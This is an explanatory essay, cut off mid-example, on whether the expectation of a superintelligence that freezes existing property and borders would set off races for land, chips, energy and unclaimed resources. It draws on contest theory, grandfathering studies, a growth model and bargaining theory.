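# Would expecting a superintelligence that protects existing boundaries intensify races for resources?

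## What it would mean for an AI to protect existing boundaries

Nobody has built a superintelligence, an AI system or group of systems far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers who expect one disagree about what it should do. Some want the first one only to stop people, firms and states from crossing each other's boundaries without consent, and otherwise to leave their choices alone. Such a system is a boundary-preserving AI. If it protected whatever each party owned on the day it arrived, owning more on that day could be an advantage for a very long time. People who saw the day coming might acquire land, energy supplies, chips and rights in space beforehand. Researchers have barely studied whether they would, though they have written a good deal about parts of the question.

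### Critch's boundaries

The idea of a boundary used here comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) describes it as a membrane in a generalized sense, a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network and a national border. A boundary has to mark a real division in the world, so an arbitrary rule doesn't qualify, and it can't rest entirely on the living system's own opinion of where it ends. Social norms protect boundaries, for example by setting an accepted procedure for crossing them. In a culture where people ask before touching, an employee who wants to hug the boss has to ask first.

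Critch wants the concept because of a gap in bargaining theory, the branch of game theory about how parties divide the gains from a deal. When players can make commitments or meet repeatedly, game theory usually allows a huge range of stable outcomes, so theorists add a rule that picks one. The best-known rule is John Nash's. It requires a disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if bargaining fails. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be those fallback payoffs and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the payoffs from a deal. Nash's solution is the feasible deal that maximizes

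$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

A better fallback gets you a better deal even if you never use it. Suppose two people are dividing 100 dollars and care only about the money. If both get nothing when the talks fail, the solution is 50 each. If one of them has an outside offer worth 20 dollars, which lapses once the two make a deal, that person gets 60 and the other gets 40.

The formula takes the fallback payoffs as fixed, but in real life they aren't. If someone threatens you during a business negotiation, you might call the police instead of just going home, which makes the other person's fallback much worse. Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953. Critch responds that a fallback stays constant only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation. People need a safe place to walk away to, which for many is their home. So we can find the disagreement point by looking for boundaries.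 The first question is whether each party already has a strong physical membrane around it. If not, the next is whether a social convention protects a boundary. If there is no such convention, the last is whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on.

Critch labels this part of the post as research ideas, and it is more a sketch than a theory. The biology in it isn't new. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that entire fields already treat boundaries as essential to living things. Critch agreed and added that the gap was in economics and game theory.

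This has a consequence for ownership that Critch doesn't draw. What you can fall back on if you refuse an offer depends on what lies behind your boundary. A state with farmland, power stations and chip factories inside its protected boundary can turn down more offers than a state with none of these.

### A first AI with one job

Critch ends by saying that whether AI causes human extinction depends largely on whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind and those around physical territory and cyberspace. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, turned this into a proposal for what a powerful AI should do.

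Chris Lakin's 2023 post *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* collects Dalrymple's statements and calls the result an "MVP morality", after the engineering term "minimum viable product". Ideally, the first very capable AI would pursue whatever humanity would want on full reflection, but that looks extremely hard to specify. It may be easier to remove the risk of catastrophe first and work out the rest of ethics later. The AI would then need only the part of morality that keeps everyone safe. Boundaries are a candidate for that part because crossing them seems to be what makes many harmful acts wrong, and because researchers have some hope of defining them mathematically.

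In posts from August 2022 that Lakin quotes, Dalrymple imagines a "night watchman", an AI that does nothing beyond guaranteeing a baseline of security to its citizens, who may include other AIs. Its objective measures how far anyone has violated each citizen's boundaries, with zero for no violation and negative numbers for violations. It also measures how far each citizen falls short of baseline access to natural resources. The AI's score is the worst figure among all citizens, so it can't improve its score by sacrificing one person for the comfort of many.

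Dalrymple expects that an AI that protects existing boundaries could stop people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, since a tumour grows inside the boundary. Consent also complicates the task. In Lakin and davidad (2024), *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple gives the example of an overzealous AI that would block surgery unless patients had some way to open their own boundary.

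In December 2022, davidad published a fuller plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It includes a minimum standard for outcomes, for example that everyone has the resources for at least their previous standard of living. It also includes a time limit, perhaps of decades, so that an early and imperfect arrangement wouldn't become permanent.

Dalrymple, who wrote the best-known version of the proposal, no longer fully backs it. A note from March 2024 marks that post as largely outdated, and in 2026 he left ARIA, the British research agency where he had directed a programme on safeguarded AI. Later that year, he said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that the original plan had assumed the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, which he now considers out of reach. He puts his hopes in a coalition of well-aligned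 AIs instead.

Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, also independently proposed this idea at the scale of states in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). The superintelligence would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences, but would leave individual murders to national police.

### From bodies to property

The proposals go some way beyond protecting bodies, which alone would not settle who owns a copper mine. Critch's list includes the yard fence and the national border. Lakin and davidad record that Dalrymple agreed, to a first approximation, when Lakin suggested that the boundaries worth protecting might include those of nations and institutions. Neyman's watchman explicitly defends territory.

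Protecting every kind of property goes further than protecting boundaries of the kind Critch describes. A fence separates one household from its neighbours in roughly that way, but a block of shares or a permit for an orbit separates nothing and exists because registries and courts recognise it. Such property could still count under Critch's second test, on the grounds that a social convention protects it, but that would extend these proposals, which don't require it. Someone could agree with everything Critch writes about membranes and still think that a billionaire's portfolio isn't covered.

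Some of the proposals may not fully protect property. Dalrymple's objective gives every citizen a minimum of resources and has no separate term for what anyone owns above it, although seizing a large estate might still count as a boundary violation. Neyman would have the watchman refuse to honour premature claims to large parts of space. A reader who replied to Neyman's post, however, thought it probably reasonable to set each party's fallback on Earth at whatever present property rights would give them in a world without war, but thought this would be hard to do for resources that nobody has claimed yet.

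In the extended version, the AI protects holdings, which are whatever a person, firm or state controls or owns, such as land, energy supply, chips, shares and orbital rights. The freeze is the moment the AI starts protecting holdings against anyone who would take them, though owners can still sell them or give them away. The baseline date is the date at which the AI records holdings for protection. In the central case this is the day the AI arrives, but its designers could choose an earlier one.

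### How an AI-run institution could keep a rule in force

Human governments also promise to protect property, and they fall. An expected freeze would matter more than a constitution only if people had reason to think it would last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives such a reason. Its argument requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but not superintelligence. The paper is about lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is far less uncertain than before. Who owns what could be such a feature. The paper mostly discusses what is feasible and only briefly what is likely.

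Past regimes ended through invasion, the death of leaders, new technology that favoured new values, or revolt. An AI-run institution could guard against all of these, and against the loss of the rule it enforces. It could keep digital copies of the rule in many places. If accidents damage the copies independently, the chance that errors corrupt a majority of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. With enough copies, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could wipe the rule out. The institution could also store an entire AI mind that understands the rule. This would help with property in particular, because the original rules will have gaps, such as who inherits from an owner who has made a digital copy of themselves. The stored AI could decide such cases.

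Drift is the harder problem, because an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning might shift its goals. For a difficult case, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original judge, which has had no chance to drift, and telling it only what it needs to know. Several copies could receive the evidence in different orders and then compare verdicts. AI systems on long assignments would work under supervisors that had learned less and so had less chance to drift, and the institution could reset the supervised systems to a tested state whenever the job allowed.

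AI could also help an institution enforce its rules. A ruler who depends on soldiers can lose their support, but if loyal AI systems ran the army, the police and the power stations, people could not bring the institution down by refusing to cooperate. Surveillance would be affordable too. In 2022 it cost about 10 dollars an hour to rent hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain, and the authors expect that price to fall a long way. The institution might only have to keep others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space outside its reach.

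Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years. They consider the arguments about storage and enforcement solid, but are less sure that the motives of AI systems can be kept fixed. The conclusion also has two large preconditions. Someone has to work out how to make AI pursue the goals its builders intend, and the institution has to start out with military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers agree to it. They suggest that rivals might agree because even parties who can't trust each other's promises could design an AI together that embodies a compromise, then arm it to enforce the compromise on all of them.

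For someone buying land for ordinary returns, a freeze lasting a few decades, like the one Dalrymple had in mind, would give most of the incentive to buy now that a permanent freeze would. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the first 50 years account for about 91 percent of the present value of a constant income. A guarantee lasting millions of years matters to actors who care about the far future for its own sake, or who expect the really valuable resources to become usable late.

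### The question in four steps

The worry about a rush for resources then goes like this:

1. States, laboratories and firms expect a superintelligence that protects boundaries.
2. They expect the protection to cover whatever they hold on the day it arrives.
3. Under that rule, holding more on that day means a larger share for as long as the rule lasts.
4. So they acquire what they can before that day, and sooner than they otherwise would have.

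None of the works above discusses the question in this form. Neyman comes closest, with the ban on premature claims to space, but the concern there is that such claims would be illegitimate and hard to undo. Neyman doesn't discuss a scramble before the watchman exists. The steps could also easily fail. The second fails if the baseline date is set earlier, and the third fails if what people own today turns out to be a negligible part of what a superintelligence makes available.

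Step 4 describes a resource race, which is competition to acquire assets before rivals do. It differs from the AI race, which is competition to build the most advanced AI first. A government that buys foreign farmland is in the resource race even if it has no AI programme. A laboratory that trains a larger model on rented computers is competing in the AI race. Chips and power stations are useful in both races, so a company that builds a giant data centre might be securing holdings, trying to win the AI race, or serving customers.

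The same promise could also ease the AI race while intensifying the race for resources. Neyman presents the watchman as the possible centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China that averts an all-out AI race. That race is dangerous partly because each side fears that an enemy will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. A credible guarantee of everyone's borders might remove much of that fear but still give each side more reason to widen its borders before the guarantee begins.

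There are three main views of how expecting such an AI would affect races for resources. The first, which draws on formal models of races for unowned resources, is that it would set off a rush, because whatever you acquired before the AI's baseline date would stay yours. The second is that guaranteed boundaries would reduce rivalry, since parties who can't lose what they have don't need to take more for safety. The third is that what people held when the AI arrived would matter little, either because the new wealth would dwarf it or because the AI, or whoever controlled it, would not honour old property claims.

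## The view that an expected freeze would set off a rush

A rush could happen without anyone being aggressive or unusually greedy. It would be enough for several parties to want a larger share of something valuable, expect the freeze to fix the shares, and still be able to add to their holdings beforehand. Economists call this a contest, in which people spend resources to win a prize or enlarge their part of it. *An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook chapter, contrasts contests with the usual subject of economics, which is how people trade what they already own. Contest theory studies how they came to own it. It suits an expected freeze well because whatever people had acquired by the baseline date would be the starting point for all later trade.

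### A prize shared in proportion to holdings

Suppose that after the freeze a group of actors will divide something worth $V$ in proportion to what each of them holds on the baseline date. Actor $i$ holds $h_i$ units, everyone together holds $H$, and so $i$ receives $V h_i/H$. Another unit costs $c$. Acquiring it raises $i$'s holdings, but it also raises the total, which dilutes every unit that $i$ already has. The net gain from one more unit is the derivative of $i$'s payoff:

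$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_i}\left(V\,\frac{h_i}{H}\right)=V\,\frac{H-h_i}{H^2}$$

This is the prize times the others' holdings, divided by the square of total holdings. A rush begins only if this value exceeds $c$ for somebody.

Suppose two actors hold 50 units each and compete for a prize of $V = 1{,}000$, and each further unit costs $c = 1$. The next unit is worth $1{,}000 \times 50/100^2 = 5$ to either of them, so both start acquiring. Each further unit adds less as the total grows, and they stop when the gain has fallen to 1. Corchón shows in *The theory of contests* (2007) that each of $n$ identical contestants stops at $(n-1)V/(n^2c)$, which here is 250 units. Total holdings have then risen from 100 to 500, but each actor still has half. Each receives 500, as it would have without the rush, but has spent 200 on acquiring units.

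Both would have been better off staying at 50, but neither can safely do so alone. If one holds back, the other's best response is to go up to about 174 units, which wins 78 percent of the prize and leaves about 653 after costs, while the one who held back gets 224.

If the prize is worth only 150, the first extra unit brings in 0.75 and costs 1, so nobody acquires it. This threshold exists because people already own things. In Corchón's standard contest, everyone starts with nothing, and any prize sets off some spending because a tiny effort would win all of it if nobody else tried. When two equal holders already have assets, the prize has to be worth more than twice the cost of replacing everything the two of them own. With very many equal holders, it has to be worth more than the cost of replacing everything they all own.

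$V$ is also a present expected value, so an actor has to discount it for delay and for the chance that the AI never arrives, protects nothing or uses a different baseline date. A risk-neutral actor values a 15 percent chance of gaining 1,000 the same as a certain 150. Someone who thinks the freeze is that unlikely is right to do nothing. In the example, the rush starts once the probability passes 20 percent, so a modest change in opinion could suddenly change behaviour.

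Total spending rises with the number of contestants. If the same 100 units are spread over ten actors with 10 each, and the prize stays at 1,000, the first extra unit is worth 9. Each actor stops at 90 units. Together they have spent 800, and each still has a tenth of the total. As the number of contestants grows, the cost of all the holdings approaches the full value of the prize. The loss of a prize's value through what competitors spend to win it is called rent dissipation. Cornes and Hartley (2001) found the same limit for large contests among unequal contestants, provided that the return on extra effort stays bounded. There would therefore be more waste if dozens of states and firms expected a freeze than if only two great powers did. People in laboratory contests tend to spend even more than the equilibrium amount.

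When actors start with unequal holdings, the pressure to acquire more is strongest on those who are behind. If one actor starts with 300 units and the other with 50, and the prize is again 1,000, another unit is worth only 0.41 to the large holder, who would already get most of the prize and would mainly be diluting existing units. It is worth 2.45 to the small holder, who expands to about 248 units and increases its share from 14 percent to 45 percent. The small holder gains 112 after costs, while the large holder loses 309 without having done anything.

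That result holds only if the small holder can acquire units as cheaply as the large one, which is often false. A poor state can't borrow on the same terms as a rich one or a large technology company. Corchón shows that when costs differ, contestants with lower costs spend more and get larger shares, and those with high enough costs don't take part. If a rush did come, actors with cheap capital who believed they were behind someone else would most likely lead it.

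### Bought, built and unowned assets

The example assumes that anyone can get more units at a constant cost. That assumption is wrong for many of the assets people worry about, and the consequences differ a good deal.

The supply of land is roughly fixed, so a buyer gets another hectare only when someone else gives one up, and the purchase doesn't dilute other owners' claims. If 100 units share a prize of 1,000, each unit carries a claim worth 10. Once everyone expects the freeze, no owner will sell for less than the land's ordinary value plus 10. The price jumps by that amount, and later buyers pay in full for whatever they hope to gain. The wealth goes to the people who owned the land when the news spread, some of whom sell and take it in cash. Very little is wasted apart from fees and brokers' time. If people agree about the freeze, the price rises but there is not much of a rush to buy.

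If people disagree about whether a freeze is coming, there can still be a rush, though in a different form. Those who expect the freeze before the market does have reason to buy early and quietly, at the old price, from people who don't expect it. The sellers will regret having sold if the buyers are right. National territory is a harder case because states rarely sell it. A government that wants more before the baseline date may have to threaten its neighbour or invade, and then both sides spend on armies. Unlike a higher price, which transfers money from buyer to seller, this military spending uses up resources.

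Chips, power stations and data centres can be built, and they earn money whether or not a freeze ever comes. Corchón's model represents this with a prize that has a fixed part and a part that grows with total effort. Suppose each unit still costs 1 but returns 0.5 in ordinary use. The two actors who started with 50 each now build up to 500 each instead of 250. They spend 900, get 450 back in useful output, and lose 450, compared with 400 in the original example, where the extra units had no other use. The loss is larger because the return halves the net cost of each unit, and the actors respond by building more. The return also lowers the prize needed to start a rush. With a prize of 150, the first extra unit brings an expected gain of 0.75, which is less than its full cost of 1 but more than its net cost of 0.5, so a rush begins where there was none before.

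This counts only the effects on the contestants. A rush to build may also benefit outsiders in ways a rush for land doesn't, since it could leave them with cheap electricity and plentiful computing power. Corchón points out that a planner who would stop a fight over a monopoly might subsidise a contest in research. But a new chip factory or grid connection can take years, so if people came to expect a freeze soon, the supply of chips and power would be nearly fixed for a while, like the supply of land. Their prices would rise, and the gains would go to whoever already had them to sell.

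Waste is worst for assets that nobody owns yet, if the law follows first possession, the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, set out the standard model. An unclaimed asset yields a flow of income worth $R$ a year at the start, growing at rate $g$. The interest rate is $r$, which is higher than $g$, and establishing a claim costs $C$ once. A lone claimant in no danger of being beaten waits until one year's income equals one year's interest on the cost, $Re^{gt}=rC$. Competing claimants can't wait. Each tries to get in just before the others, which pushes the date of the claim back to the first moment at which it breaks even:

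$$\frac{Re^{gt}}{r-g}=C$$

Suppose claiming the asset costs 1,000, the interest rate is 5 percent and the asset's income grows by 3 percent a year. A lone claimant waits until the asset yields 50 a year and is worth 2,500, and makes a profit of 1,500. Racing claimants move about 30 years earlier, when the asset yields 20 a year and is worth only the 1,000 it costs to claim, so the winner makes no profit.

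A race dissipates the full value of a resource only if the claimants are alike. If one of them can establish the claim for 600 and the rest need 1,000, that claimant moves just before the others would break even and keeps about 400. Lueck and Miceli add that if everybody knows who has the advantage, the others have no reason to enter, and the advantaged claimant can wait for the best date to claim. Lueck (1995) argued that the law tends to use these differences by granting possession at the point where claimants differ most. A race can also have useful by-products. In *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, Leonard and Libecap studied water rights in the western United States, which went to whoever first put the water to beneficial use. They judged the system efficient compared with the feasible alternatives, partly because it encouraged people to search for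 good sites.

Two features of the model apply here, although it isn't about AI. The first is that owners ordinarily have to guard what they have taken, and Lueck and Miceli note that adding this cost to the model delays the point at which claiming becomes profitable. A superintelligence that guarded every claim for free would remove the cost and so make claiming profitable sooner. The second is the deadline. If the AI is going to refuse new claims in ten years, a claimant who would have waited 20 years for an asset to become worth having can no longer wait that long. What counts as possession would then matter a great deal. If an entry in a register is enough, claims are cheap and someone will claim everything at once, but if a claimant has to occupy and use the asset, only those who can afford to do that will take part.

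### When past use decides future rights

The closest formal parallel to an expected freeze comes from environmental economics. When a government first limits fishing, pumping or pollution, it usually gives out the new rights in proportion to what each firm used in the past, a practice called grandfathering. In *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, Costello and Grainger (2022) studied how firms behave when they expect this.

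Costello and Grainger's model has two periods. In the first, firms are unregulated. In the second, a regulator caps total use and hands out rights that firms can trade. A farmer pumping groundwater, for example, normally stops when the last unit of water just pays for itself. If each unit pumped now also brings a larger, valuable allocation later, the farmer gains by pumping more, even at a loss on the extra water. All the farmers have this incentive, so they deplete the aquifer faster than they would if they expected no regulation. Costello and Grainger call this a race for allocation, and they find that under conventional grandfathering the unregulated period is almost always worse than if nobody had expected a market.

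In a simulation of a hypothetical market in fishing rights on the high seas, based on satellite tracking data on 4,898 fishing firms, anticipation of grandfathering substantially lowered both fish stocks and welfare. The market opened with so few fish that stocks needed years to return to the level they would have had without regulation.

The worry about a freeze is the same, except that shares would depend on what each party held rather than what it used. But much of the harm in the fishery comes from depleting a shared stock, and a company that buys office buildings before a freeze depletes nothing. The argument applies best to things like unclaimed minerals or crowded orbits, where whatever one party takes leaves less for the rest.

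If the AI recorded holdings as of some past year, nothing anyone did now could affect their share, and the contest model would no longer predict a rush. Costello and Grainger doubt that a past baseline still works in environmental markets. Users of almost any unregulated resource have by now heard that rights might one day be based on past use. Often nobody measured that use. Governments also ignore the advice to set the baseline in the past. The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and based the first permits, issued in 2005, on emissions between 2001 and 2004, which may have given firms a reason to emit more in those years.

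The legal scholar Jonathan Nash, in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, explains why backdating becomes less effective with repeated use. It works because people don't know that a race is under way, or don't know what will decide it. After a few surprises, they start to guess which date and measure the government will choose and adjust their behaviour accordingly, or they lobby for ones that suit them. Nash proposes continually varying the criteria within limits, so that nobody can prepare for them.

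A superintelligence would presumably impose a freeze only once, so people couldn't learn what to expect from earlier ones. Past holdings of some assets would also be easier to measure, since land and share registers already record who owned what. The lobbying seems harder to avoid, because anyone who has grown rich since a proposed baseline date has a strong reason to fight for a later one. A backdated baseline would remove the incentive to rush only if people believed the date would hold.

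Costello and Grainger propose reversing the formula, an approach they call reverse grandfathering. Existing users still get rights for free, but they have an incentive at the margin to use less before the market opens. In the simulation, this performed far better than ordinary grandfathering. An AI could in principle apply such a formula to holdings, but it would then be redistributing property, not just protecting what people have.

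### Maresca's growth model

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) is the first work discussed here that deals with AI, although it contains no AI that protects boundaries. Maresca, an economist at New York University, studies how households behave if they expect AI to speed up economic growth and take over all human work when it arrives. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI workers. Maresca assumes that richer households will control more of these workers, whether through markets or politics. The model is relevant to a freeze because each household's share of AI labour is permanently fixed on the day AI arrives.

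If household $i$ owns capital $k_i$ on that day and total capital is $K$, its allotment of AI labour is

$$l_i=\frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\int_0^1 (k_j/K)^{\lambda}\,dj}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly wealth determines the outcome. At $\lambda=0$ every household gets the same allotment regardless of wealth. At $\lambda=1$ allotments are proportional to wealth, so a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more. It gets 21 percent more at $\lambda=2$ and 46 percent more at $\lambda=4$. As the exponent grows, the richest household takes nearly everything. Contest theory has used such an exponent since the economist Gordon Tullock introduced it in 1980. A lower exponent weakens the rush. In the two-actor example, each side would stop at 125 units instead of 250 if shares rose only with the square root of holdings.

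An extra unit of capital now benefits a household in two ways. It earns the ordinary return, called the rental rate, and it raises the household's claim on AI labour if the AI arrives next year. Maresca calls the value of the second benefit the strategic premium. It is the probability of arrival next year, times $\lambda/k$, times the discounted value of all the wages the AI workers will ever earn, weighted by how much the household will value extra income at the time. For a household too small to affect the total, and with $\lambda=1$, this is the same calculation as in the contest model, where the prize is divided by the amount of capital used to compete for it.

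All households reason this way, and Maresca assumes they are identical, so they all save more and nobody's share changes. Maresca describes this as a form of prisoner's dilemma, because each household has a reason to save more whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they agreed to save less.

The extra saving makes capital plentiful, which drives down the rental rate. But households can also lend their money, and loans don't count towards the allotment of AI labour. If the interest rate equalled the rental rate, buying capital would bring the same return as lending plus the premium, so every household would want to borrow to buy capital and none would lend. The interest rate therefore has to rise above the rental rate until households no longer want to borrow to buy more capital.

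To put numbers on this, Maresca assumes that productivity grows by 1.8 percent a year before the AI arrives and by 30 percent a year afterwards. The probabilities of arrival come from two sources, the forecasts of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and those of the forecasting site Metaculus, which put more weight on the next few years. The interest rates in the first year are these:

| How strongly wealth counts | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
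|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| $\lambda=1$ | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| $\lambda=2$ | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| $\lambda=4$ | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

One-year rates start at roughly 10 to 16 percent when allotments are proportional to wealth, against about 3 percent when wealth doesn't affect them. Most of the effect comes from introducing a proportional link, and making the link steeper adds little. This is useful for the argument about a freeze because a rule that lets people keep what they have is closer to proportional than to winner-take-all. The near-term Metaculus forecasts also produce a much larger jump in one-year rates, so short-term behaviour depends on how likely people think arrival is in the next few years.

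The savings figures are harder to believe. Households in the proportional case initially save about 80 percent of the economy's output. When wealth doesn't count, their saving rate is negative for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be rich later and would rather consume now. Maresca calls the 80 percent "admittedly extreme" and expects real-world frictions to moderate the response, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

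Several of the assumptions make the model more likely to predict a rush. The most important is that the amount of AI labour never changes. Total labour stays at its pre-AI level and only its owners change, so one household can gain only if another loses. Maresca assumes this deliberately, to separate redistribution from growth, and mentions the alternative of letting people build more AI labour. If owners could add AI workers by adding chips, a household that came late could still catch up, and being rich on one particular day would be less of an advantage.

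The date of arrival in the model also doesn't depend on what households do. In reality, their savings would pay for data centres and research, which could bring the AI sooner. The saving would then not be pure waste, because it would bring growth forward, and "dilemma" would be a less apt description. Maresca acknowledges that the model omits this link between investment and arrival.

The model's most important simplification for who wins is that all households are identical and share the same beliefs, so none gains on another. If a tenth of households expected the AI and the rest didn't, the believers would borrow from the others to buy capital, and would hold a larger share when the AI arrived. Interest rates might move much less than in the model, because most lenders would see no reason to demand more. Maresca says that the forecasts used in the model probably differ a lot from the average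 household's beliefs, and lists mixed beliefs and unequal wealth among the extensions worth making.

The rise in interest rates also depends on the allotment counting the capital a household owns, without deducting its debts or crediting its loans. If the AI recorded net wealth instead, a loan would earn the same strategic premium as a machine. It follows from Maresca's equations, though the paper doesn't discuss the case, that the gap between the interest rate and the rental rate would then close. The extra saving would push both down. Ordinary interest rates today would therefore be evidence against Maresca's version of the rush, but not against every version.

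Finally, the model has only one kind of wealth, which people can always make more of, so it can't predict whether they would seek farmland, chips or orbital slots. In an economy with land, some of the extra saving would presumably bid up land prices instead of adding to the capital stock.

### Spending to improve a fallback

Each of these calculations includes a prize whose division depends on what each party holds. A freeze alone doesn't create such a prize. If the AI guarantees that your power station stays yours, and nothing else follows from owning it, your gain from building one doesn't depend on how many your rivals have. You might build more because ownership is safer, but you would be racing others only for assets that are unowned or in fixed supply. The rush would spread to everything people can hold only if holdings on the baseline date affected how people later divide something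 else. Maresca assumes such a link, and bargaining theory gives a reason to expect one.

Much of what a superintelligence made available would have no owner on the day of the freeze, and the parties would have to agree on how to share it. Each party's bargaining power would depend on its disagreement point, which is what it would get if they failed to agree. Suppose two people are splitting 100 dollars evenly under Nash's rule. If one of them gets an outside offer worth 20 dollars, the split becomes 60 and 40, so it is worth paying up to 10 dollars for the offer. If both get such an offer, the split is even again and both have lost what they paid.

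How much people spend in this way depends on the rule they expect to use, as Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) showed in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*. In their model, two parties each have some secure land and dispute a further piece. Each divides a fixed amount of labour between farming and "guns", which stand for anything that strengthens its position if talks break down, including lawyers. Once they have chosen how many guns to have, the parties could fight, and the side with more would have better odds. Both prefer to divide the disputed land peacefully, because each extra hectare is worth less than the one before, so half for certain is better than an even chance of all or nothing. No fighting takes place, so the guns matter only because they change what each side could expect from a fight.

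Anbarci and colleagues compare three rules for dividing disputed land. Under split-the-surplus, both parties gain the same amount over what they would expect from fighting. Under equal sacrifice, both give up the same amount compared with the best deal they could have hoped for. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lies between the two. When the parties are identical, each receives half the land under any of the rules, but split-the-surplus leads to the most guns and equal sacrifice to the fewest. Since guns take labour away from farming, both parties are best off under equal sacrifice.

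This is because the rules distribute the loss from arming differently. Under split-the-surplus, a gun directly improves your fallback, and you keep that benefit while the other side bears part of the loss because there is less surplus to share. Under equal sacrifice, diverting labour to guns lowers your best possible outcome, which counts against you, and the gun helps only indirectly, by lowering the other side's best possible outcome. Nash's solution was too hard to compare analytically, but in simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

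The ranking holds when the parties are identical or fairly similar. When they differ enough, no single rule is best for both, although in numerical tests the ranking failed only when the differences were substantial. This limit is important because the parties might be a superpower and a small state. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, a later paper that extends the model to parties who can also trade, finds that when the gains from trade are large, at least one of the other rules can support peace without arming, whereas Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. When the gains are small, every rule the paper considers leads to arming.

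Land and power stations, unlike guns, produce something, so acquiring them to improve a fallback is less wasteful. But the rule for dividing resources still matters. If people expect the AI, or the treaty that creates it, to divide new resources by a formula that gives heavy weight to each party's fallback, then each unit acquired beforehand is worth more. Critch's suggestion that bargainers look for the disagreement point behind existing boundaries would make fallbacks harder to attack once the boundaries were fixed, but it would also increase the incentive to enlarge them while the boundaries could still move. A rule that gave fallbacks less weight would weaken that incentive, though theorists haven't settled on one. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor offers several ways to choose fallback points that depend less on threats and asks readers to treat the problem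 as open.

In the model of Anbarci and colleagues, the parties have a reason to arm only because some land is disputed. If all the land were secure, making guns would use labour and gain nothing, so neither party would make any. A freeze that covered everything would create that situation from the baseline date. Before then, each party could still use resources to enlarge the part it held securely.

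## The view that guaranteed boundaries would calm rivalry

States acquire things out of fear as well as a desire for more. A government may stockpile chips, seize a strip of borderland or subsidise its own power stations because it fears what a stronger rival could do to it later. If states believed that a superintelligence would protect existing boundaries, they would lose this fear and might be less eager to acquire things.

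Almost everything researchers have written in support of this view is about the AI race or preventive war. None of it measures how a guarantee would affect purchases of land, energy or minerals, so its implications for the resource race have to be inferred.

### A promise from the likely winner

If one country got advanced AI well before the others and gained a decisive strategic advantage, the others would fear that it would use this advantage to threaten their survival as states. Patell and Guest (2026) call this "trampling" in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A government that expected it might attack before the leader gained that advantage, even at some risk of nuclear war. It might also develop its own AI more recklessly to keep up. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), stresses that stability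 depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are correct. Besides defences and threats of retaliation, he considers reassurance, which means making the status quo attractive enough that an attack isn't worth it.

The philosopher William MacAskill suggests a promise of this kind in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The United States would find a credible way to commit to sharing the benefits of AGI and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that those countries felt less need to race for AGI themselves.

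The essay also has a more ambitious version, in which China lets the United States go alone through the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. In return, the United States commits to sharing power and benefits afterwards and to protecting Chinese sovereignty, and China can verify American compliance. China would be certain of a fairly good outcome and would no longer risk an American victory that ended Communist Party rule. The United States could then slow down at the most dangerous point. MacAskill calls this a hard ask and warns that many of the essay's ideas may turn out to be misguided.

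MacAskill thinks the promise would also serve American interests, because 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie and a 20 percent chance of nothing. On average the two are equal, so the first is better only for someone who dislikes risk.

### Even odds of everything or almost nothing

Fin Moorhouse works through a similar case in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In his example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they make no deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each thinks it has an even chance of winning. They could instead agree now to have 5,000 units each.

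The gamble brings 5,000.5 units on average, so the deal offers no more than the gamble does. Its attraction comes from how Moorhouse assumes the two powers value resources. They care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In mathematical terms, their utility is the logarithm of what they control. The expected utility of the gamble is then

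$$\tfrac12\log_{10}(10{,}000)+\tfrac12\log_{10}(1)=2=\log_{10}(100)$$

The gamble is therefore worth 100 guaranteed units to each power, a fiftieth of what the deal offers. Each would accept anything above 100, so 200 units are enough to satisfy both, and the remaining 9,800 are the gain from making a deal.

If one side has a probability $p$ of winning, the gamble is worth $10^{4p}$ units to it and $10^{4(1-p)}$ to its rival. The gain from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000:

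$$S(p)=10{,}000-10^{4p}-10^{4(1-p)}$$

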